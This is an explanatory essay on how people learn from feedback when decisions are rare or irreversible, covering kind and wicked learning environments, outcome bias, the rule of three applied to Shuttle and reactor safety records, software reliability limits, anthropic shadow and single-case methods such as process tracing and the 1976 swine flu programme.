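# Learning from mistakes when experiments cannot be repeated, including in AI safety

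## When does experience teach people to judge better?

People learn from experience when they get feedback, which is information about how their own judgements and decisions turned out. Some jobs provide a lot of feedback and others almost none. Psychologists have found that this explains much of why some professionals become more accurate over a career while others only become more confident. The difference matters most for decisions that are rare and cannot be fully rehearsed, such as going to war, approving a reactor design, setting policy in a pandemic or releasing a powerful AI system.

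The psychologist Robin Hogarth (2003), in *Educar la intuición*, compared two experts, a weather forecaster and a physician in a busy emergency room. The forecaster makes a prediction every day and soon learns how accurate it was. The physician has to decide fast and mostly sees only how the patient responds in the short term. Some patients go home and never come back, others move to another department, and the physician seldom learns what happened to them. The physician's diagnosis also leads to treatment, which changes the patient and so alters the evidence on whether the diagnosis was correct, whereas a forecast has no effect on the weather.

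Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, called a learning environment "kind" if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is lacking or misleading. A person in a wicked environment may learn nothing, or may learn something false and become sure of it. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* divides Hogarth's wicked category in two, using "wicked" for inaccurate feedback that leads people to false conclusions and "unkind" for delayed or inconsistent feedback.

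Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) later gave a more exact version in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They separated the setting in which people gather information (L, for learning) from the setting in which they apply it (T, for target). For example, a personnel manager might see how past recruits with various test scores turned out, then use the test to choose among new candidates. The environment is kind if L and T match or differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. At the extreme, L and T have nothing in common, as when the manager goes by physical appearance and appearance has no bearing on the work. More cases will average out random error but may not correct a systematic mismatch. With enough noise, however, a person can predict worse in a kind environment than in some wicked ones.

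### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to determine when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists came from rival traditions. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action and needed no other. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each candidate, and still felt this after data from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

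They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that cues someone could in principle identify have stable relationships to later events. People must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, better play reliably improves a player's chances without winning every hand. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Traders get fast feedback as prices move, but it doesn't help them because there is no stable pattern to learn. Emergency physicians more often lack the second condition, because the signs they see do indicate disease but the results go to other people.

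Neither confidence nor a job title is a good guide to whether either condition holds. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain well but hail less well, and auditors who are expert on accounts receivable may be much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm, so the two conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions.

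Kahneman and Klein subtitled their paper "A Failure to Disagree", but some differences survived. They had different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong. Klein still disliked the word "bias", and Kahneman was still fascinated by persistent errors. Their most important practical difference was over formulas and other formal methods. Both accepted the evidence of a review by Grove and colleagues, which compared human judges with mechanical prediction in 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. When organisations resist such methods or struggle to make them work, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome and Klein a reason to doubt the methods. This disagreement matters less than it seems to for rare, high-stakes decisions, because an algorithm needs a body of similar cases,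 a measurable criterion and conditions that are unlikely to change. When a decision is the first of its kind, a formula has little more of this to work with than an expert does.

### Five defects of feedback

"Wicked" covers several different troubles, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Feedback on a decision can come late. Hogarth sent text messages at random moments, four or five times a day, to 24 managers in five countries and asked about the last decision each had made. They had received or expected feedback on about 65% of their decisions, and about 35% of the feedback took more than a week. Much of the feedback was also uninformative. The sample was small, and Hogarth did not claim it was representative. But these were everyday business decisions, and feedback on a twenty-year energy policy would take even longer.

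The events that matter can be rare. Most borrowers repay, so a loan officer sees few defaults to learn from. If 2 loans in 100 default, an officer who approves every application is right 98% of the time without learning to spot the two that will default. For this reason, Kahneman and Klein give lending as an example of a task that should go to algorithms, which is possible because lenders have records of enough loans.

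People often don't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, ask how an employer could assess the performance of applicants it rejected. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and a manager picks 20 of the 100 at random. About 16 of the 20 will succeed, and the manager may credit this 80% success rate to good judgment. To correct that impression, the manager would need to know how the 80 rejected applicants would have done. About 64 of them, also 80%, would have succeeded.

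A decision can also change the outcome that was supposed to test it. Hogarth's standard example, taken from the medical author Lewis Thomas, is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were plain. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients. Unlike the employer, whose problem is with the options not taken, the physician clearly saw the result of the option he took but misread it.

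Finally, the world can change between one case and the next. In an example from Hogarth and colleagues, the local university lowers its admission standards, and the applicant pool no longer includes the strongest candidates. The personnel manager, unaware of this, keeps using lessons from earlier years. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and use. Change does no harm if people can learn its pattern, as they do with the seasons.

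An experiment can fix some of these defects, but running one may mean accepting worse results for a while. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. The tips then confirm his belief, whether or not he has any insight. To test his judgement, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, which would lose him money if his judgement was good. People are often unwilling to accept losses to learn this kind of thing. Managers may abandon a new process after one bad result and so never discover whether the result was bad luck. Psychologists call this the "hot stove" effect.

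### Irreversible errors

All five defects reduce or distort information, whereas irreversibility limits the number of tries. An irreversible error is a mistake whose consequences nobody can undo, or one that removes the chance to try again. A surgeon who takes out the healthy kidney instead of the diseased one may learn of it the same day and with certainty. That feedback cannot help the patient, though other surgeons can learn from the case. The personnel manager, by contrast, can reverse a bad appointment but may go on hiring for thirty years without getting any better at it.

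Costly errors are different again. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, studied what they called exactingness, the severity of the penalty for a given mistake. Participants in their experiments saw a number W, chose a number Q, and received a score of

points = 500 − α(Q − D)²

where D was the correct answer, which depended on W plus some random error. The multiplier α sets the exactingness. An answer that misses by 50 earns 475 points if α is 0.01 and loses 750 if α is 0.5. Nobody told the participants how the scoring worked. They performed best at middling levels of exactingness. At α = 0 every answer would score 500 and there would be nothing to learn from; when α is high, the researchers argued, people meet one bad score after another and keep switching strategies instead of refining one. Incentives improved performance in lenient conditions but not in exacting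 ones. So severe penalties can hold back learning even when each result arrives at once. But the participants could always try again.

When an error really does rule out another try, people have to learn beforehand from smaller failures, models, or near misses, which are events that could well have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. The worst case is an error that leaves nobody able to try again. People still disagree about whether building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, is such a case.

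### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Even prompt and complete feedback must be interpreted carefully when luck affects the outcome. Suppose Ann knows that an urn holds 80 red balls and 20 black ones, and she bets $100 at even odds that the next ball drawn will be red. Her expected gain is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60. Ben takes the other side of the bet, so his expected loss is $60. One time in five the ball is black, and Ann loses despite making a good decision while Ben wins despite making a bad one. Losing gives Ann no reason to bet differently next time, because she already knew the odds.

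A bystander who thought the urn equally likely to hold 80 red balls or 80 black ones, however, would learn from the draw. After a single black ball, the bystander should put the probability that red was the better bet at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. An outcome is evidence about the odds, and it can improve later decisions to the extent that the odds were uncertain. It provides less evidence when the odds are closer to even. If the urn held 55 red balls and 45 black, and someone put the ball back after each draw, a person who always bet on red would be ahead after ten draws only about half the time, and after a hundred draws about 82% of the time. Many real decisions have odds closer to 55% than to 80%, and people cannot make them a hundred times.

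People judge decisions by their results even when the results should make no difference. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or money gambles and how each had turned out. The students rated the thinking behind a decision more favourably when it had turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated it with 692 in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), and found the same bias.

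Einhorn and Hogarth offer reasons why the habit of judging decisions by their outcomes is so hard to break. People have spent their lives learning from outcomes, which are visible and often unambiguous, while judging the process behind a decision is complicated and requires a correct understanding of the task. The bias may even affect people before the outcome is known. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high than when they are low. They suggest that people foresee that the outcome will influence how their effort is judged, and that effort will probably look wasted if success was unlikely from the start.

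### Making better feedback

Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay for business readers, argues that wickedness is a property of how a person learns, not of the field itself, so an investor can make a wicked field somewhat kinder by writing down each decision and reviewing it later. That seems right when results are late, missing or muddled. Hogarth similarly suggests that emergency physicians, who cannot trace every patient, could follow up a sample. The argument is less convincing for events that almost never happen, because recording decisions does not provide more cases to learn from.

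Simulation can add outcomes to learn from. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who watched the simulated outcomes of a chance process, one after another, gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. But the experimenters already knew the rules of those processes, whereas a simulated war or pandemic is only as good as its designers' understanding of the real one.

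Organisations can also create feedback or learn more from the feedback they already have. A post-mortem is a structured review, after an event, of what happened, why, and what to change. It can teach an organisation far more than whether the event was a success or a failure. In forecasting, people can state probabilities beforehand and score them afterwards, which builds a record of whether the events they gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In red-teaming, a group attacks a plan or system to find its weaknesses while there is still time to fix them.

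## How much does a short or accident-free record prove?

When a system has never failed, its operators' only feedback is a run of successes. That run gives some information about the risk of failure, though usually less than people assume, and statisticians can calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a fixed chance p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

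(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one failure in n trials would be more than 95%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate much above 3%.

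The US Space Shuttle flew 24 times before the loss of Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. For those 24 flights, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the chance of losing a Shuttle per flight, and the exact equation gives 11.7%. So the flight record alone could not rule out a loss rate of one in nine flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, and wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

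The 24 safe flights were almost useless for deciding whether the engineers or the managers were right. If the risk of losing a flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was 99.98%. The clean record was therefore only 1.27 times as probable on the managers' estimate as on the engineers', a figure called the likelihood ratio. The loss of the next flight was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'. The Shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

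### Comparing a small risk with a smaller one

Likelihood ratios also show how long a clean record has to be. Suppose engineers want to know whether a risk is 1% or 0.1% per trial. Each success is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as probable if the risk is 0.1%. These ratios multiply, so it takes about 255 successes in a row to reach 10 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. A single failure is ten times as probable if the risk is 1%, so it cancels the evidence from all 255. Smaller risks require longer records. It takes about 25,600 successes in a row to reach 10 to 1 in favour of a risk of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10,000.

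Even 10 to 1 evidence may not settle which risk is the true one, because the conclusion also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Someone who started at even odds would now be 91% confident of the lower risk, but someone who had good reason to think the higher risk ten times as likely would only be at even odds.

Bayesian statistics builds that starting point into the calculation as a "prior", a probability distribution for the failure rate before the new data. Using a prior meant to represent ignorance doesn't avoid the choice, because there are several of these and they give different results. After 24 safe flights, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives a 3.8% chance of losing the next Shuttle. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 2%.

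*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using the relevant information people have. For the Shuttle, this included the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Feynman cited a study by the range safety officer, which found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Many of those were early models, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which suggests a risk of about 1 in 25 per launch from the boosters alone. If we give this prior the weight of one failure in 25 flights, 24 safe flights lower the estimate to 1 in 49. Both the weight and the choice of comparable rockets are judgements. NASA officials objected that the older rockets had carried no crew, but Feynman could not see why a crew by itself would make a rocket more reliable.

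The same paper warns that using a 95% upper bound to be cautious can backfire when the number goes into a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Take a machine that could fail in ten different ways and has run 300 times without failing. Each type of failure has an upper bound of 1%, and the ten bounds add up to 10%. But because no failure of any type occurred in those 300 runs, the upper bound on the machine's total risk is also 1%.

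### Small risks over long periods

If the chance of an event is p in each period, the chance of at least one event in T periods is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use nuclear war to illustrate how yearly risks accumulate. A 1% risk each year amounts to a 63.4% risk over a century, though people may mistakenly add the yearly risks and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. The 63.4% figure assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that the years are independent, and neither is obviously true of relations between nuclear powers.

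Adding up the risk from each year of operation can produce a probability above 100%, which is impossible. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, two writers in a French newspaper counted four reactor explosions in 14,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. They multiplied this rate by 30 years and by the number of reactors, and got a risk of nearly 50% for France and more than 100% for Europe. With the same inputs, the cumulative formula gives about 39% for France and 71% for Europe. These figures are still high, and they still depend on the assumption that European reactors are as dangerous as the world average has been.

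The formula also shows why a long period without nuclear war proves less than it seems to. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of 81 such years in a row would be about 44%, so the record is unsurprising even at that risk. The 95% upper bound on the annual risk is about 3.6%, which would make nuclear war almost certain within a century.

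### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. For some equipment in civil airliners, regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so they did not consider the demand unreasonable.

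In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

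A successful test gives little evidence about what will happen after it ends. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who began with no opinion about it. If that ignorance is represented their way, the program's chance of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To be as confident of a billion more hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, or about 114,000 years.

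Fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated time between failures rose only from 289 to 1,054. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another debugging experiment and estimated that one program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough for flight, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

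Engineers can try to build a very reliable system out of less reliable parts. For instance, three teams might each write a program for the same task, and the computer would use the majority answer. If each program fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 in a trillion. But the programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

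That experiment worked because the programs were unreliable enough to fail. With very reliable programs, nobody could check the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failures, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

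Some engineers conclude that nobody should put probabilities on design faults, because the numbers encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed when they returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argued that uncertainty remains whether or not anyone states it, and that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can establish. Cheap computing now allows much longer simulated tests, but the main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test program can detect a wrong answer.

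### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. At the time, US reactors of the relevant types had operated for some 200 reactor-years without a melt. From that record alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor-year, which is about 1 in 67. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, so nearly all of its reassurance came from analysis rather than from the clean record.

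The analysts used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or does not. A fault tree begins with the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. From the rates of these failures and errors, the analysts could calculate the probability of an accident that no one had seen. They admitted that they could not prove they had included every sequence, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the total much. In 1978, after a critical review, the Commission said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figures as reliable. The next year, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

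Researchers have since compared such calculations with the worldwide record, but they disagree about what to count. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) included only commercial reactors where a significant amount of fuel had melted. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) also included experimental reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) used a shorter list.

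| Source | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, counting Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, counting Fukushima as one | 10 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |
| *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* | 3 to 5 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 |

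Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Raju counts them separately because all three contribute to the total of reactor-years. But one tsunami disabled them all, and the usual statistical model treats accidents as independent. Three seems the right count for estimating how many reactors will melt down, while one seems closer for judging how strong the evidence is. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, found that no authoritative and comprehensive public record of nuclear accidents existed, and had to compile one from the literature.

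The observed rates in the table are all between 4 and 14 times the WASH-1400 estimate. But the study covered only US water-cooled reactors, while the accidents include those at Chernobyl and at two French gas-cooled reactors. The reactors at Fukushima and at Greifswald in East Germany were of the same general types as those in the study, but Three Mile Island is the only US plant on Raju's list, and one US accident is too few to refute or confirm the estimate.

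The record is stronger evidence against some later claims. Officials of India's nuclear power company put the risk of core damage at the Kudankulam plant at 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. Using a simple model in which all reactors share the same risk, Raju calculated a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate is that low. This shows that the world's past reactors were much less safe than the officials' figure, but it does not directly refute a claim about a new design, which might be safer. Raju also tested models in which safety improved exponentially, and still found it virtually impossible to reconcile the industry's figures with the record. But that conclusion depends on how closely the new reactors resemble the old ones.

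Escobar Rangel and Lévêque show that estimates based on the same ten accidents can differ by a factor of 60, depending on such assumptions. A model with a constant risk gave a rate of about 1 in 1,500 for 2011. Allowing for steady improvement over time lowered the estimate to about 1 in 31,000, close to the industry's calculations. A model that gave more weight to recent accidents put it at about 1 in 510, because Fukushima had just happened.

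### When the record itself misleads

These calculations assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, however long the record is. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because people use it differently. Twenty-four Shuttle flights, usually with the main engines at 104% of their rated power, were poor evidence about how the engines would perform at 109%, the setting NASA planned to use to lift heavier payloads. Data on the materials suggested that turbine blades would crack in about half the time at the higher setting.

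Change can also make things safer. The *Reactor Safety Study* warned against multiplying its accident rate by the thousand reactors that might exist in 2000, since later plants would probably be safer. That caution was reasonable, but the expected improvement also needs evidence, because new designs can introduce new faults.

A different problem arises if an accident would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a huge asteroid impact, and an impact kills everyone 90% of the time. About 500 planets escape an impact, and about 50 of the other 500 have survivors. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or 9%, have an impact in their history. Historians who took this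 as the frequency of impacts would underestimate it by a factor of more than five, and if impacts always killed everyone, they would find no impacts at all.

Critics accept this arithmetic but deny that it calls for a correction. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues against treating the effect as a bias like survivorship bias. For example, if the risk of impact is 50%, a planet has a 50% chance of having living inhabitants and no past impact. If the risk is 1%, the chance is 99%. These probabilities give the ordinary likelihood ratio, no matter how deadly the impacts are. In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

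The disagreement is about whether survival counts as evidence of a lower risk. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that, with enough planets, someone was bound to survive whatever the risk. But a high risk would also leave fewer people living late in a planet's history, after a long quiet period, so being one of those people still seems to be evidence of a lower risk. I find this objection stronger than the argument for the shadow, though it only restores the usual calculation, with its wide upper bounds on the risk.

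The dispute also concerns only events that could wipe out the observers, so it doesn't apply to Shuttle or reactor failures, which leave many people alive to record them.

### What can supplement the count

When whole-system failures are too rare to count, engineers can estimate their probability from the failure rates of parts. This is how the *Reactor Safety Study* reached its estimate of 1 in 20,000 from only 200 reactor-years of operation. The method assumes that analysts have thought of every important route to disaster and know which parts can fail together. Raju cites a 1966 General Electric assessment that put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year. General Electric assumed that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years and multiplied the three chances together. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators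 at once. If each generator had independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would have been about 1 in 100 billion. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history of the 1975 work, fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses but gave realistic odds of a meltdown only with sufficient data and imagination.

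Precursors, meaning smaller failures and near misses that could have led to something worse, provide more cases. The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per mission, that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, whereas NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000. The estimate assumes that the future will resemble the later, better half of the record. (Why NASA discounted such warnings is a separate question.)

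Analysts who use precursors to estimate the risk of disasters also have to assume that small and large accidents follow the same pattern. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* used 99 nuclear events of varying cost to estimate the frequency of the most expensive, and found that standard safety analysis underestimated the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, assembled a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies based on the official severity scale. "Dragon kings" are extreme events that are larger than the pattern of smaller ones would suggest. If they have different causes from minor accidents, counting minor accidents will not show how common they are.

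A causal model of how a failure would happen can in principle cover conditions that nobody has tried. Feynman praised the usual way of developing aircraft engines, in which engineers learn the limits of the materials, then test each component, and only then assemble the engine. But a model can look more scientific than it is. To predict how far hot gas would erode the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters, NASA used a formula fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value, so the erosion could plausibly have been twice as deep as predicted. Mathematical proofs about software have a similar weakness, since they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be incomplete.

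Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has produced eight reliable systems out of eight, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the ninth will be reliable is about 90%. A long test without failures would raise that chance, but not to the level required for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the larger system so that its safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms.

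## What can be learned from a single event, and how do people misread it?

Counting failures leaves out the details of how each accident or battle unfolded. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on how organisations learn from rare events, contrasts using such an event to estimate a probability with using it to make sense of what happened and why. People can learn far more from an event by studying it closely than by counting it, but they can also more easily fool themselves.

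### Getting more out of one event

As flying becomes safer, commercial aviation has fewer accidents to learn from. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story rather than a single data point. The idea comes from *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), which described two strategies for organisations with little history to learn from.

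An organisation can learn more from a single event by examining it in more detail and from more points of view. For example, a company that has bought another firm for the first time can look at more than the final profit, such as how long the negotiations took and which employees left. It can ask more people to interpret what happened, including people at the firm it bought. It can also judge the purchase by several standards, such as its cost, its speed and its effect on staff, since a success by one standard may be a failure by another. Much of this information is available years before anyone knows whether the purchase paid off.

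The other strategy is to simulate experience. Near-histories are events that almost happened, such as a collision that two aircraft narrowly avoided. Hypothetical histories are events that people construct by asking what could have happened if some detail had been different. In both cases, people treat the event that happened as one draw from a range of possible events and try to learn about the whole range.

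March and colleagues distinguished between a reliable lesson, which members of an organisation share and keep to, and a valid one, which helps them understand and predict the world. One of their examples is a pilot who avoids a collision. The event is evidence of danger, because two aircraft came too close, and evidence of safety, because the pilot coped. An airline could teach all its crews to agree on either interpretation, but their agreement would not make it correct.

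Before the First World War, many European officers drew the same wrong lesson from the Russo-Japanese War. They had watched Japanese infantry take entrenched Russian positions in 1904 and 1905, and concluded that determined attackers could overcome modern firepower if they accepted heavy losses. Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For* quotes the historian Michael Howard as observing that every major power went on the offensive as soon as war broke out in August 1914.

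Agreement is still useful when people have to coordinate. Two pilots on a collision course need the same rule about which way to turn, and almost any shared rule is better than each pilot following their own, however clever. Asking more people to interpret an event makes agreement harder to reach, but it makes someone more likely to notice a mistake.

### Testing a causal claim about one case

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single war or revolution. Many use process tracing, in which they break a causal claim into intermediate steps and look for evidence of each. For example, if a memo persuaded a president, he must have seen it before he decided, and notes of his meetings may show him repeating its arguments.

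Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) classifies such evidence by how much it can prove. A "hoop test" looks for something that should be there if the claim is true. Suppose an investigator starts out 50% confident in the claim, and the chance of finding the evidence is 95% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. Finding it would raise the investigator's confidence to 66%, and failing to find it after a proper search would lower it to 9%. A "smoking gun" is something that would be very surprising if the claim were false. If the chance of finding it is 20% when the claim is true and 1% when it is false, finding it would raise confidence from 50% to 95%, while not finding it would lower confidence only to 45%.

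So a single case can provide a lot of evidence, even though it has only one outcome. The main weakness is that investigators have to judge these probabilities without measurements, usually when they already know the outcome. Two documents may also come from the same person and so count as little more than one. Investigators need rival explanations to compare, because evidence supports a claim only if it fits the claim better than it fits the alternatives.

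A causal claim also implies a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), proposed standards for telling a serious counterfactual from a fantasy. A serious counterfactual should state exactly what is different, change as little of the known history as possible, and fit well-established theories and statistics. Ideally, it should also have other checkable implications.

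People can disagree about what caused an accident even when the record is nearly complete. The historian of science Peter Galison studied air accident investigations partly to understand the limits of historical inquiry. Flight recorders capture the crew's words and movements, and a billion dollars in liability may depend on what investigators conclude about the cause. Investigators must still decide how far back to trace the causes, whether to a pilot's last action, the airline's training or the regulator's rules.

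### The 1976 swine flu programme

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a virus related to the one scientists believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests later suggested that it had infected about 230 soldiers there. Most people under 50 had no antibodies to it. On 13 March David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo recommending a national vaccination programme. President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

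The programme began vaccinating people on 1 October and reached more than 40 million. No epidemic followed, but doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary but sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. They published their account as *The Swine Flu Affair* in 1978.

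The programme included tens of millions of vaccinations, so epidemiologists didn't have to rely on a single event to judge whether the vaccine caused the paralysis. They could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and they found roughly one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, mostly within a few weeks of the injection. Timing alone would have been poor evidence. In October, three elderly people died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and several states suspended vaccination. But if people of that age die at a rate of 5% a year, about 14 in every 100,000 will die on any given day, even without a vaccine.

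We have only one case from which to work out why the government committed itself in March to vaccinating everyone, but the order of events is strong evidence against the idea that the election produced the plan. Ford was running for president, and Ronald Reagan beat him in the North Carolina primary on 23 March, the day before the announcement. If electoral politics had produced the plan, the White House should have been the first to push for it. But the CDC's outside advisers had met on 10 March, and Sencer's memo was ready ten days before the primary. The election may still have made Ford more willing to accept the plan.

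Neustadt and Fineberg put more weight on how health officials had framed the choice. Manufacturers needed months to grow the vaccine in eggs, so officials had to decide quickly whether to produce it, but they could have waited until the autumn to decide whether to inject it. At least one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but Sencer's memo treated the choice as "go or no go". Ford announced both production and vaccination, and the urgency of production can explain only the first. This supports Neustadt and Fineberg's view that officials had tied two separate decisions together.

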